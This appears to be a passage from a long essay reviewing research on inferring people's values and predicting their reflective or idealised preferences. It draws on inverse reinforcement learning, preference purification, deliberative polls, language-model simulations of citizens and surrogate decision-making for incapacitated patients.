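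*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that an agent's behaviour doesn't fully reveal its rewards, even if the agent plans optimally. Suppose a traveller enjoys arriving in each town but finds leaving it equally unpleasant. If she always ends up at home, she will take the same route as a traveller who has neither feeling, so an observer can't tell them apart by their routes. This ambiguity doesn't affect predictions of their routes, but it matters to anyone who wants to know how their trips felt.

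A learned reward can also include things that are not values. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel behaviour, warns that if a model leaves out some of a person's circumstances, the reward may absorb her beliefs or constraints. For example, a woman who drives to work because there is no bus may appear to like driving. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) extends the problem to an agent's beliefs about the world, which can only partly be inferred from its behaviour.

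*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies people who are still learning how to get what they want. Lonnie is one such person. He drank milk on his early trips and clear drinks on later ones, so an observer who gave every trip equal weight would misjudge his aims. The researchers prove that an observer can recover the preferences under some models of how people improve, and show that no such guarantee is possible under others.

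### Inferring values from other values

People care about many things they never get a chance to choose. De Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin but is confident that the cousin would not want a scorpion in his bedroom. This confidence comes from assuming that the cousin values his health and knows that scorpions sting, not from watching him deal with scorpions.

de Font-Reaulx argues that such inferences can extend what an AI system learns from behaviour, because people value many things as means to others. If *r(o)* is the value of an outcome *o* for its own sake, its total value to a person is

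V(o) = r(o) + the sum of Impact(o, x)

The sum covers every further outcome *x* that *o* affects. *Impact(o, x)* is the difference *o* makes, by the person's own beliefs, to the value she expects from *x* happening or not:

Impact(o, x) = [V(x) × P(x | o) + V(not-x) × P(not-x | o)] − [V(x) × P(x | not-o) + V(not-x) × P(not-x | not-o)]

In the paper's example, Miriam gets vaccinated against flu. Suppose having flu is worth −100 to her and not having it is worth 0. She believes her risk of flu is 0.05 with the vaccine and 0.20 without it. The impact of vaccination is (−100 × 0.05) − (−100 × 0.20), or 15. If she doesn't value being vaccinated for its own sake, the total value of vaccination to her is also 15.

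De Font-Reaulx adds that the probabilities should describe what vaccination would cause. Otherwise, if doctors vaccinated mainly frail people, vaccination might look harmful just because the people who got it were already frail.

An observer can also infer how much Miriam values an outcome from how much she values a means to it. If he knows that vaccination is worth 15 to her and that she thinks it lowers her risk of flu by 0.15, he can infer that avoiding flu is worth 100 to her. He can then predict that she would value a mask at 2 if she thought it would lower her risk by 0.02, even if she has never considered wearing one. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning may miss this by treating vaccination as rewarding in itself. The two explanations would give different predictions if Miriam learned that she was already immune, because she would then have no use for the vaccine as a means of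 avoiding flu.

The simplest idealisation replaces her false beliefs with true ones and changes nothing else. If her true risk without the vaccine is 0.06, the corrected value of vaccination is −5 + 6 = 1. If the injection also gives her a sore arm, so that *r(o)* is −4, vaccination is worth 11 given her own beliefs but −3 given the true ones, so her idealised self would want her to skip it.

The observer has to know what Miriam believes before he corrects anything. If he assumed she knew the true risks, he would think she was paying 15 to reduce her risk by 0.01, and would conclude that flu was worth −1,500 to her. He would then expect her to go to absurd lengths to avoid it.

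The formula shows how to calculate the corrected want, but de Font-Reaulx leaves open whether an AI should serve it. His example is a person who smokes only because he falsely believes that smoking barely affects his health. An idealising subjectivist can say that smoking is bad for him, but that doesn't settle whether a machine should refuse to buy him cigarettes. The formula also doesn't explain where the *r* values come from. Correcting Miriam's beliefs about flu doesn't change her *r* values, but the donor suspects that visiting a farm would change what she values for its own sake.

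### Predicting oneself with the same kind of model

People may need such inference even in their own case. Paul, McCoy and Ullman, in *Modal Prospection*, doubt that looking inward reveals much. They cite an experiment in which people chose among four identical stockings. People were more likely to choose the ones they examined later, but none of the eighty reasons they gave mentioned the order. When the experimenters asked whether the order could have influenced them, only one person agreed.

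Paul and colleagues propose that people predict themselves much as they predict others. People seem to judge whether a dropped glass will break by running a rough mental simulation of the physics, and whether a friend will go to the cinema by simulating his beliefs, desires and planning. With a *self simulator*, a person would do the same for herself by imagining a situation, seeing how she responds, and inferring her preferences from her response. Alvin Goldman defended an alternative view, in which she would start with the preferences she expects to have and run her actual decision-making process on them. Paul and colleagues think it is too early to say which kind of simulation people use.

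In one survey, people imagined making far-fetched choices, such as becoming a vampire or exploring the universe with aliens. Afterwards, 75% of participants from the general US population and 53% of philosophers said they had learned something about themselves. This suggests that imagined choices can be informative. However, nobody checked whether the lessons were true, and many of them were about people's personalities or how satisfied they were with their lives.

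If the proposal is right, the donor can imagine a week on a chicken farm and treat her imagined reaction as evidence about her values. She should correct it for bias as she would a real choice, since someone who ignores the effect of order on her purchases will probably leave it out of her simulation too. She also needs to know enough about the farm to imagine it accurately, or she may learn only how she pictures a farm. Paul and colleagues note that people may lack such knowledge about experiences that would transform them.

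### Separating values from biases

All these methods assume that an observer can distinguish a person's values from her mistakes. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show that behaviour alone isn't enough for this, even if the observer favours simple explanations and knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. They model a person as a *reward function*, which represents what she values, and a *planner*, which turns those values into actions and contains all her biases.

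Here are five accounts of Alice, all of which predict that she will set off for the café and end up with a doughnut:

| Account | What she values | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | The café meal more than the doughnut | Sensibly, until temptation is close |
| Reversed | The exact opposite | Mistakes each value for its opposite, then chooses as in the ordinary account |
| Perfect | Doing whatever she in fact does | Always takes the best next step |
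| Perverse | Avoiding whatever she in fact does | Always takes the worst next step |
| Indifferent | Nothing | Follows the same routine whatever she values |

Observing Alice further doesn't help, because the accounts all make the same predictions about what she would do. Choosing the simplest account doesn't help either. The last three accounts add only a line or two to a full description of her behaviour, and Armstrong and Mindermann prove that they are among the shortest in any reasonable programming language. The reversed account is about as short as the ordinary one, since it only adds two minus signs.

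They also conjecture that the ordinary account is longer than the last three, because it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it operates. For example, one experiment found that the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for various goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. If the ordinary account is 20 bits longer than a rival, the prior in Christiano's formalisation gives it about a millionth of the rival's credence, and no observation of Alice will change that ratio.

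Someone who used the reversed account to help Alice would work directly against her. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as a version of Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption.

Yet people do interpret one another, and their interpretations often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions beyond simplicity, which they call *normative assumptions*. Evans and colleagues built some into their model. They considered only agents who tend to choose what they expect to be better, which excluded the perverse account from the start, and they counted Alice's discounting as a bias. Someone who thought living for the moment was one of her values would have drawn a different conclusion from the same walk.

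One reply is to state these assumptions openly so that others can dispute them. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that Alice values doughnuts more than the café and that she values the café more but has a weak will. The next day she says she wishes she had walked past the shop. If the observer gives this remark a probability of 0.1 on the first view and 0.6 on the second, his credence in the second rises to about 0.86. These likelihoods assume that calm regret tends to reflect a person's values. Her remark is also behaviour that needs interpreting, so someone who assumed that her regrets ran contrary to her values would reach the opposite conclusion.

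Another reply is to use evidence beyond behaviour. Ku's proposal requires the decision algorithm to match the brain's causal structure as well as its output. If a brain scan showed that Alice compared the café with the doughnut before she acted, this would count against the indifferent account. But the observer would still need a rule for which brain states count as valuing something and whether the value is positive or negative, and that rule would depend on an assumption about what values are.

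The result is less of a problem for a definition like Christiano's, which doesn't require separating a person's values from her biases, though someone still has to choose the process of reflection. An observer who has only seen Alice buy lunch must also infer what she would conclude after reflecting, and separating her values from her biases was supposed to help with that inference.

### Whether there is a rational agent underneath

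Armstrong and Mindermann assume that a person has a reward function and ask whether anyone could find it. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, question whether there are coherent underlying preferences to find. They criticise *preference purification*, in which economists treat inconsistent choices as errors and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen without those errors. In their view, these economists picture a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a shell of human psychology, but don't explain how such an agent would form its preferences.

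The first example is an experiment with coffee mugs. Some students chose between a mug and various sums of money, and their median valuation of the mug was $3.12. Others first received the mug and then said at what prices they would sell it back, and their median was $7.12. Both groups could leave with either the mug or the money, so the difference looks irrational, but it doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low. A model that treats reluctance to lose things as a bias will produce the lower figure, but only because its designer decided that the sellers were mistaken.

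One method they criticise makes a similar decision for an unconscious patient. A doctor has the patient's earlier, inconsistent answers to questions about risky treatments. The method estimates how much the patient exaggerated losses and distorted probabilities, sets both to zero and recommends a treatment. This is the same correction as removing Alice's discounting, and it assumes that a consistent set of preferences would remain.

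Infante and colleagues test this assumption by imagining Joe, who takes cake or fruit depending on which is nearer the front of a cafeteria counter. They also imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but unlimited information, intelligence, attention and self-control. SuperReasoner knows how much he would enjoy the cake and how good the fruit would be for him. If these facts don't settle which is better, he will still feel drawn to whichever is in front, and he makes no mistake in reasoning if he takes it. He could adopt a fixed preference for the sake of consistency, but he would have to invent it, and we could not work out from facts about Joe which one he would invent.

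The argument is less damaging when the person could be wrong about a fact. Infante and colleagues accept that customers who pay more than necessary for the same electricity are probably making a mistake, because tariffs can be ranked objectively by price. Miriam's belief about her risk of flu seems similar, whereas there is no such external standard for judging a wish for cake.

*The econ within or the econ above* defends preference purification by distinguishing *procedural* rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from *structural* rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together. The paper argues that structural rationality can explain the idea behind purification without an inner rational agent. This seems right, since an idealised self is hypothetical and need not exist inside anyone. But consistency only requires the students to settle on one price for the mug,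 and either $3.12 or $7.12 would do.

Infante and colleagues describe a more cautious rule from the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, which follows a person's choices where framing makes no difference and accepts ambiguity elsewhere. Suppose one student would give both of the median answers, depending on how the experimenter asked. She would prefer the mug to $2 and $9 to the mug under either framing, but her preference between the mug and $5 would depend on the question. If her values don't settle which she prefers, an observer's probability that her true valuation is above $5 would not describe any fact about her.

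## How well considered judgments can be predicted

An observer who thinks that Ben would want the tuna if he read the label can show him the label and see what he does. Nobody can check a prediction about a fully idealised self this way, because no one has ever observed such a self. Researchers have instead tested predictions about smaller changes, such as a few extra minutes of thought or a weekend of discussion. How relevant their results are to reflective preferences depends on how close each change comes to idealised reflection.

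### Quick answers and slow ones

*Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) describes an attempt to predict *slow judgments*, which people make after extended thought, research or discussion. The project was a collaboration between Oxford and Ought, an organisation that studied how machine learning could support deliberation.

Ought's *Predicting Slow Judgments* explains that if a judgment takes five hours, each example a machine could learn from also takes five hours to produce. People can give many quick answers in that time, but these are only sometimes reliable. A student who watches 30 seconds of a video lecture can tell that it is inaudible, but she might need hours to discover that it is full of errors. The researchers hoped that an algorithm could learn when first impressions are reliable, and so predict slow judgments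 from many quick ones and a few slow ones.

The study used two tasks. In the estimation task, people gave a probability that one quantity was smaller than another, for example that a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms, without looking anything up. In the fact-checking task, they gave a probability that a statement by an American politician or journalist was true, and they could search the web. Everyone answered each question three times. For estimation, they had 15 seconds, then another 60, then another 180. For fact-checking, they had 30, 90 and 360 seconds. More than 800 volunteers gave about 25,000 judgments.

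The algorithms had to predict slow answers that the researchers had held back. The score was the average squared difference between the predicted and actual answers, so predicting 0.7 for someone who answered 0.9 added a squared error of 0.04.

| Method | Error, estimation | Error, fact-checking |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict 50% | 0.138 | 0.137 |
| Copy the most similar participants | 0.115 | 0.127 |
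| Find hidden patterns across people and questions (SVD) | 0.102 | 0.124 |
| The same idea with a neural network | 0.136 | 0.130 |
| Regression on everyone's answers to the question | 0.098 | 0.123 |
| Predict the true answer with certainty | 0.216 | 0.242 |
| Predict the typical answer, given the truth | 0.111 | 0.112 |

The last two methods had access to the correct answers. Of the others, the regression did best. Compared with always predicting 50%, it reduced error by 29% on estimation and 10% on fact-checking. But it ignored who was answering, so it predicted how people in general would answer a question. When the researchers removed all but about 3% of the slow answers from the training data, the best errors rose only to 0.112 and 0.127, so quick answers preserved about two-thirds of the improvement. But for about four in five test answers, the algorithms did not have the same person's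 quick answer to the same question, so the scores are a poor measure of how well someone's first thoughts predict their later ones.

Evans and colleagues concluded that their data set was a poor test. Slow answers were more accurate than quick ones, but by less than the researchers had hoped, so the algorithms had little change to predict. The median participant answered only five questions in each task, which made it hard to distinguish differences between people from noise. The best two-thirds of participants may not have differed in skill at estimation. Many questions were so easy that people were nearly certain, or so hard that they stayed near 50%. Each task had fewer than 2,500 questions, too few for the algorithms to learn to recognise a hard question from its wording.

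The researchers recommended collecting more answers from each person, using tasks that reward longer thought, and asking questions that are not about facts. They had tried one such task, which asked machine-learning researchers how useful various papers were for their own work, but too few people took part. That task was the closest the project came to asking about people's values.

The scores are now mainly of historical interest. The language models tested in 2018 could not learn from so little data without overfitting. Current models can check many political claims themselves, which should help, since knowing the truth gave the lowest error on fact-checking. But a good predictor also needs to know how people respond to the truth. Predicting that everyone would be certain of the right answer did much worse than always predicting 50%. Even a perfect score would have shown only an ability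 to predict how opinions about facts change within eight minutes.

### Simulating informed opinion

Political scientists have tried to estimate the effect of a larger change, in which a voter comes to know as much as the best-informed people like her. They start with a survey that measures people's opinions, their political knowledge and their background. A regression then estimates how opinion varies with the other two. In a simple version,

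P(support) = F(a + b × K + c × X + d × K × X)

Here K is a person's knowledge score, X is her background, such as her age or income, and F turns the total into a probability. The researcher estimates *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* from the data. The last term allows knowledge to affect different groups differently, so it might move rich and poor people in opposite directions. To predict a respondent's informed opinion, the researcher keeps her background the same, raises K to the top of the scale and recalculates the probability.

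Larry Bartels used this approach in "Uninformed Votes" (1996), a study of the six American presidential elections from 1972 to 1992. In *How smart is the American voter?*, Bartels says he wanted to know how closely voters' choices matched those they would have made if fully informed. On average, a person's probability of voting for a candidate differed by about ten percentage points from their simulated informed probability. Many of these differences cancelled out across the electorate, but Bartels still found that sitting presidents did almost five points better than they would have with informed voters, and Democrats almost two points better. Scott Althaus applied a similar method to policy questions from the 1988 and 1992 election surveys. The public looked more progressive than its simulated informed counterpart on some issues and more conservative on others.

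The main objection is that knowledgeable people may differ from others in ways the survey didn't measure. Suppose that 60% of well-informed older renters support a new tax, but only 40% of poorly informed ones do. The simulation would predict that informing the second group would raise its support by 20 points. But suppose that 70% of people who trust the government support the tax, and 30% of those who don't, however much they know. If three-quarters of the well-informed renters trust the government and only a quarter of the poorly informed ones do, the difference in trust fully explains the gap in support. Then teaching the poorly informed renters about politics would have no effect on their support. Adding trust to the regression would solve this problem, but the researcher can never be sure that no other unmeasured trait is having a similar effect. The donor faced the same difficulty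 when she tried to learn from philosophers' views on factory farming.

The simulation also falls far short of idealised reflection. Althaus's book *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics* quotes Jane Mansbridge's definition of enlightened preferences, which includes the knowledge people would have if they could live out the consequences of each choice before deciding. Sobel thought no single person could accumulate this experience. The top of a survey's knowledge scale represents only what some respondents already know, and the simulation doesn't give anyone more time to think about it.

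### Informing people and letting them deliberate

Experiments avoid the problem of unmeasured traits by informing some people at random and comparing them with the rest. A London School of Economics blog post (LSE, 2014) describes an experiment in which researchers told respondents where the American parties stood on the issues. Respondents remembered the information, and opinion moved towards the Democrats. The effect was strongest among those who had known least and absent among those already fully informed.

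Bartels's simulation had moved votes slightly away from the Democrats. The two results are compatible, because the experiment came later and supplied only one kind of information, but they show that the effect of "more information" depends on what people learn. An experiment measures the effect of the facts its designers chose, while the simulation estimates the effect of whatever distinguishes knowledgeable people.

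*Deliberative polls* add time and discussion. The political scientist James Fishkin developed them in the 1980s to find out what a representative sample of the public would think if it could consider an issue in depth. As *Beyond Polarization* (2026) explains, participants receive briefing materials, talk in small groups with a moderator and hear from a panel of experts. Researchers survey them before and after, and compare the changes with those in a control group. According to *DeliberationBench* (2026), average opinions often change substantially, and participants learn a measurable amount about the subject. On complex policy questions, opposing political groups can move much closer together.

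Deliberation sometimes hardly changes the average view. In 2017, South Korea held a deliberative poll on whether to finish building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. Among panel members who took a side, 57.0% wanted to resume construction at the start, 59.3% after presentations and study materials, and 59.2% after a three-day session. Individual members may still have changed their minds in opposite directions, so the stable average doesn't show that a member's initial view would reliably predict their considered one.

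Deliberative polls probably come closer to idealised reflection than anything else researchers have measured on a large scale, but they fall far short of it. The organisers choose the materials and the experts, and the session lasts only a few days. A participant's final view may also depend on who happened to be at her table.

### Current language models as stand-ins

If language models could imitate deliberation, researchers could run it as often as they liked. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) tested whether six models, including versions of GPT-6, Claude and DeepSeek, could do this. They first gave the models profiles of 640 fictional Koreans and asked them to choose between two positions on eight policy questions as each person would. With the main model, the share of a demographic group choosing a position differed from the share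 in real surveys by an average of 29 percentage points. In 110 comparisons where one group supported a position more than another in the surveys, the model matched the direction of the difference in 49 and reversed it in 51.

The simulated people were also too alike, which is a more serious problem for predicting individuals. The researchers gave them the original questionnaire, which asked for a first and second choice from a longer list. Two simulated people of the same sex, age group, education and region made identical choices 46% to 47% of the time, compared with 4% to 8% for two real people. A model like this may predict what older rural women typically think, but it misses most of the differences between them.

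The researchers then compared the models with the Shin-Kori panel. They built 498 agents per model from the records of real people in the first survey, giving each agent the person's age, sex, province, occupation and party. Before reading anything, between 29% and 89% of the agents who took a side favoured resuming construction, depending on the model. After the agents had read summaries of both sides' arguments and debated in groups of six, the figure was between 31% and 49%. The real panel ended at 59.2%, so the models' predictions were off by 10 to 29 points. A prediction that nobody would change sides would have been off by about two points.

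The groups ended in similar places even when each agent saw only its own contributions, so much of the agents' movement was not a response to one another. The agents also followed an argument more readily when the researchers labelled it as the agent's own earlier statement. With that label, between 81% and 93% of agents switched sides, although the argument opposed the position they had just taken. A person who deliberates is supposed to respond to the strength of the reasons, whoever offers them.

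Jang and colleagues could compare only the shares in each survey, because the committee did not release individual records from the later ones. The agents also had profiles with few details and a much shorter session than the panel. The study therefore shows that these models fail to reproduce a public's considered opinions from a few demographic facts, but not how well they would do with more information about one person.

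More information about a person seems to make predictions more accurate. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, cite a study in which a language model personalised with interviews predicted people's preferences, attitudes and values with about 85% accuracy. They describe this as close to the reliability of people's own answers when asked again two weeks later. But these were answers to ordinary questions, and predicting what someone says today is only a starting point for predicting what she would say after reflection.

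### What incapacitated patients would choose

Doctors often need someone to predict the wishes of a patient who cannot speak. In most American states, they must turn to a relative or another surrogate, who is supposed to make the decision the patient would have made. Researchers test surrogates by asking people who are still competent to imagine situations such as having their heart stop while they are in a coma after a stroke. Each person says whether she would want treatment, and her surrogate independently guesses her answer.

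Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, summarise 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and 151 scenarios. Surrogates predicted patients' preferences correctly about 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by patients were no more accurate than next of kin, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand didn't improve accuracy. A later review of studies relevant to dementia, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, reports a similar median, 71%, but includes more favourable evidence on discussion. In one study, surrogates who had already discussed the patient's preferences were considerably more accurate. In another, surrogates who listened to the patient talk about her values did better than those who didn't.

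Shalowitz and colleagues then tried a rule that uses no information about the individual and predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance that she will be able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards. In the scenarios where a comparison was possible, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and surrogates 78.4%, so even close relatives may do no better than a rule that treats the patient as an average American. Both figures exceed the 68% accuracy of surrogates overall, probably because these scenarios were easier.

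A high percentage can also be misleading when most people want the same thing. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* asked 200 pairs about treatment for a stroke. In one scenario the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, and surrogates predicted the patient's answer 96% of the time. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so a surrogate who knew nothing about the patient and always said yes would have been right 97.5% of the time. Researchers often use a statistic called *kappa* to correct for this, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. With pₒ as the observed agreement and pₑ as the agreement expected by chance,

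κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Since 97.5% of the surrogates also said yes, chance alone would produce agreement about 95.1% of the time. Kappa is then (0.96 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951), or about 0.18. In another of the study's scenarios it was −0.02. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* claims that surrogates are no more reliable than chance at predicting what patients want. This seems too strong in general, but some of the studies support it for particular choices.

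Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a more refined statistical predictor in 2014. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, it would use large surveys to learn how treatment preferences vary with traits such as age, religion and education, and with people's attitudes and experiences. In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), Starke and colleagues tested this kind of predictor on survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland. They trained one model on demographics, one on information likely to be in medical records, and one on richer data about personal preferences. All three predicted whether a person would want resuscitation better than the person's partner did, with accuracy of up to 70.6%.

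Earp and colleagues propose training a language model on what a patient has written and said. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, objects that if those records show what the patient wanted, doctors can read them directly, and that if the records don't show it, the model's prediction will rest on what similar people want and only sound personal. This objection is strongest when one clear statement settles the matter. A person's records might instead contain hundreds of weak clues, which a model could perhaps combine better than a tired doctor, though experiments would have to test this.

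All these predictors aim at actual preferences. According to *Paediatric Preference Prediction*, a surrogate has to identify what the patient would have decided in the present circumstances if she had the capacity. Imagining her with that capacity doesn't give her more knowledge or better judgment than she had before she lost it. A perfect predictor of the historian's answers would reproduce his mistaken picture of dementia, which his idealised self would correct. The developers of a resuscitation predictor, in a post on a BMJ blog, found it hard even to decide whether to train it on the instructions in patients' files or on what the patients would have wanted.

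Actual preferences also change. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients unexpectedly changed their preferences about end-of-life care. A prediction that matched a patient's earlier answer could be wrong by the time doctors used it. Some of these patients may have reconsidered after learning what the illness was like, and others may have been frightened or tired. An idealised self might keep the first kind of change and reject the second, but both affect the accuracy scores in the same way.

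### Asking people to reflect first

*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) describes a system that builds some reflection into learning what a person values. A language model shows the person examples of an AI agent's behaviour and asks for her opinion of each. It then guesses which features she cares about, suggests others she might have missed, and asks her whether they matter. A second model uses the whole conversation to predict her judgments of new examples. This makes it an *individual reward model*, which scores behaviour by one person's values rather than an average of many people's.

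The researchers ran two studies at the University of Waterloo. In the first, 21 participants judged whether an agent gathering apples on a small grid behaved respectfully towards its neighbours. In the second, nine participants decided whom a self-driving car should endanger when it could not avoid harming someone. The conversations took 16 to 18 minutes on average, and afterwards each participant labelled 50 scenarios. The comparison system also received examples and explanations from each participant, but without any reflective dialogue.

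| | Respectful behaviour | Self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 21 | 9 |
| With reflective dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Without it | 59% | 53% |
| Small neural network trained on 30 of the person's labels | 59% | 79% |

The gain from reflection was nine points in the first study (95% confidence interval 5 to 13) and 12 points in the second, though with only nine participants the interval was 4 to 27. The reflective system used only four examples per person in the first study and six in the second. In the second study, however, a small neural network did much better with 30 of the person's own labels and no reflection. So dialogue seems most useful when people disagree about a value and there is little data about each of them. The language model was GPT-3.5, which was already old, so a current one might change these comparisons.

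The participants labelled the scenarios after their conversations, so the dialogue may have revealed how they already understood respect, or it may have changed their understanding and made their labels easier to predict. Interviews suggest that both happened. Several participants said that the system's suggestions had made them revise their first definition, while others kept theirs. The study is more relevant to reflective preferences than most because the system had to predict judgments people made after thinking. But fifteen minutes with one chatbot is a very small part of the reflection Gloor imagined in the mansion, and Blair and colleagues did not check whether the participants still agreed with their answers a month later.

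### Checking predictions about longer reflection

In most of these studies, researchers could compare predictions with what people eventually said, but Bartels could not, because his informed voters existed only in his calculations. Predictions about incapacitated patients are also hard to check. Earp and colleagues point out that a patient who dies cannot confirm a decision, and that one who recovers may have been changed by the illness. They recommend testing predictors on competent people in imaginary situations and, where possible, on people who are about to lose capacity, since researchers could ask them about their wishes again after they recover.

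For an idealised self, there is no later moment at which anyone could ask. Suppose researchers measure how much weight people give to animals, on a scale from 0 to 100, after various amounts of reflection. The average is 30 after one hour, 35 after ten hours and 40 after a hundred. Here are two curves that fit all three results exactly:

| Hours of reflection | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10 million |
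|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady rise | 30 | 35 | 40 | 45 | 65 |
| Levelling off | 30 | 35 | 40 | 41 | 41 |

Ten million hours is a little over 1,100 years. By then the curves are 24 points apart, and a third curve could fit the same data but turn back towards zero. If the researchers choose the wrong curve, they will never see a result that shows their mistake, whereas a weather forecaster who makes the same kind of mistake finds out the next day.

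One reply is that shorter reflection can test methods for predicting longer reflection. The researchers could use the results after one and ten hours to predict the result after a hundred, then check the prediction. They could then pay some people to reflect for a thousand hours, which is about six months of full-time work. An average of 45 would count strongly against the second curve, and an average of 41 against the first. Individuals can test their predictions too. Before her month on the farms, the donor could have written down how she expected her views to change, then compared this with how they did change.

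This reply is right but limited, and few of the studies described here have gone even as far as it does. If a method repeatedly made good predictions for ten times as much reflection as its data covered, it would deserve some trust about the next tenfold increase. But going from a thousand hours of reflection to ten million takes four such increases, and nobody could check the predictions for the last one.

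Passing a short test is strong evidence for a method only if a bad method would probably have failed. Suppose there is an even chance that a method works for very long reflection. If it does, it has a 95% chance of passing a test on a month of reflection. If it doesn't, it still has an 80% chance, because most people's judgments change little in a month and almost any sensible method would predict that. Passing then raises the probability that the method works from 50% to only about 54%, while failing lowers it to 20%, so short tests are more useful for ruling out bad methods than for confirming good ones.

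Long reflection may also involve causes of change that have little effect in the first month. A person might grow lonely, adopt ideas nobody has thought of yet, or begin to modify her own mind. Ought hoped for systems that stay *well calibrated* in unfamiliar situations, so that their 70% predictions come true about 70% of the time, and that ask for help or act cautiously when unsure. A cautious system would give a wide range for the thousand-year result in the table, from below 41 to above 65. But we also need outcomes to check calibration, and we have none for a thousand years of reflection, so nobody could tell whether even that range was wide enough.

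Such a test also shows only whether people changed as predicted, not whether the change was an improvement. Someone could predict very accurately which altruists will turn into egoists after reading the novel, but that would be no reason to count those readers as idealised.

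## Whether prediction can replace decision

Suppose the donor has every reason to believe a prediction that her idealised self, after the kind of reflection she now thinks best, would give animals strong weight and send the money to the animal charity. She still has to decide whether to send it. She could treat the prediction as decisive, as one consideration among several, or as a curious fact about a person she will never be.

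Carlsmith thinks she cannot leave this choice to the prediction. He complains that an idealising subjectivist can end up as passive as a moral realist, because she too treats every choice as an attempt to match a standard outside herself, though her standard is a hypothetical self instead of an independent moral truth.

The idealised self cannot use prediction in the same way to make her own decision. Suppose a person should do whatever she would do if she were fully informed, and the donor then becomes fully informed. The rule now implies that she should choose whichever charity she is about to choose. To follow it, she needs to know her decision, which is the only fact she lacks. She cannot look it up because she has not made it yet, and she was hoping to make it by working out what she should do.

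In *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, White discusses an argument from Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi that helps explain this. A woman lying in bed thinks she will probably stay there. She cannot count this as a reason to get up, because if it persuaded her, she would have to lower the probability that she will stay, and the reason would disappear. She cannot count it as a reason to stay either, because she can overturn the prediction by getting up. White accepts the argument but says it covers only predictions about the decision someone is making at the time. The donor can therefore use a prediction about what her idealised self would decide, but her idealised self cannot use it to make that decision.

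Carlsmith allows that some versions of the view avoid the circularity. Desires often come to people without their choosing, so an idealised, fully informed donor might find that she wants to help the hens. But if she wants two incompatible things, and no further fact favours either, she will have to choose between them without a further idealised self to copy. It is then hard to see why the actual donor may not choose in the same way.

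A friend of Carlsmith's was distressed to think that his idealised self might turn out to be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that the friend can reject that self. The fact that he would become such a person under certain conditions is one more fact about him, and he has to decide how to respond to it. A strict idealising subjectivist cannot give this answer, because on her view a friend who rejected his idealised self would be mistaken about what is valuable for him. *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* quotes a passage in which Carlsmith accepts that his preferred version of the theory mostly reduces to two mundane claims, that people can be wrong about how to get what they value and that they can choose how much authority to give to hypothetical selves.

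### Discovered values and chosen ones

Gloor reaches a similar position by asking how reflection would end. If the donor's idealised values are there for her to discover, there is one fact about what open-minded reflection would lead her to conclude. On the opposite view, she has to create them by committing to some principle and making it part of who she is.

Gloor thinks reflection is partly discovery and partly decision. People who reflect can discover, for example, that a principle they liked has consequences they cannot accept. But an idea like "doing good impartially" can be made precise in several defensible ways, and which one appeals to a person depends partly on what that person is like.

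If values are partly chosen, the donor has to decide when to start choosing. She can put this off until she has learned more, which is an open-minded strategy, or protect the convictions she has now, which is a conservative one. Gloor argues that neither is better for everyone. Even the open-minded strategy, which looks safer, requires convictions, because the donor has to set up the reflection first. She must decide whether to have company, whose arguments to hear, and whether to trust a version of herself with an altered mind. If she is competent to make these decisions before she has reflected, she may also be competent to decide that cruelty is wrong. Her intuitions about cruelty may be more reliable, since she has far more experience of it than of designing experiments on copies of herself.

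One commenter on Gloor's post is reluctant to form any convictions while so much is unclear, including the nature of consciousness, and doubts that anyone could keep a conviction after hearing a persuasive argument against it, except by blocking such arguments out. Gloor replies that a conviction is little more than great confidence that one will not change one's mind, and that people with convictions can still occasionally change theirs. This possibility makes early convictions less dangerous, but it does not show that they are likely to survive better thinking. Gloor also accepts that people make mistakes both when they form convictions now and when they reflect at length, and is unsure how to weigh the two risks against each other.

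However, the donor can also leave the question to her idealised self as a deliberate choice to trust the procedure more than her present intuitions, and that choice can be a good one. A patient who lets her surgeon decide what to remove during an operation has not evaded responsibility if she chose the surgeon carefully. The donor's procedure has no track record, so she has to judge it by what she now knows and cares about.

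A person can also trust idealised reflection only in part. Carlsmith sometimes imagines a ghostly version of himself who can go anywhere and see other people's lives up close, but who is not much cleverer than he is. If the ghost told him not to do something, he would be inclined to listen. He then imagines the ghost copying itself, altering its mind and founding a civilisation, and he trusts it less as it becomes harder to understand. Gloor suggests trusting reflection on some subjects and not others. For example, someone who is sure of her altruism can leave the question of whether to create additional happy people to reflection without putting her altruism at risk.

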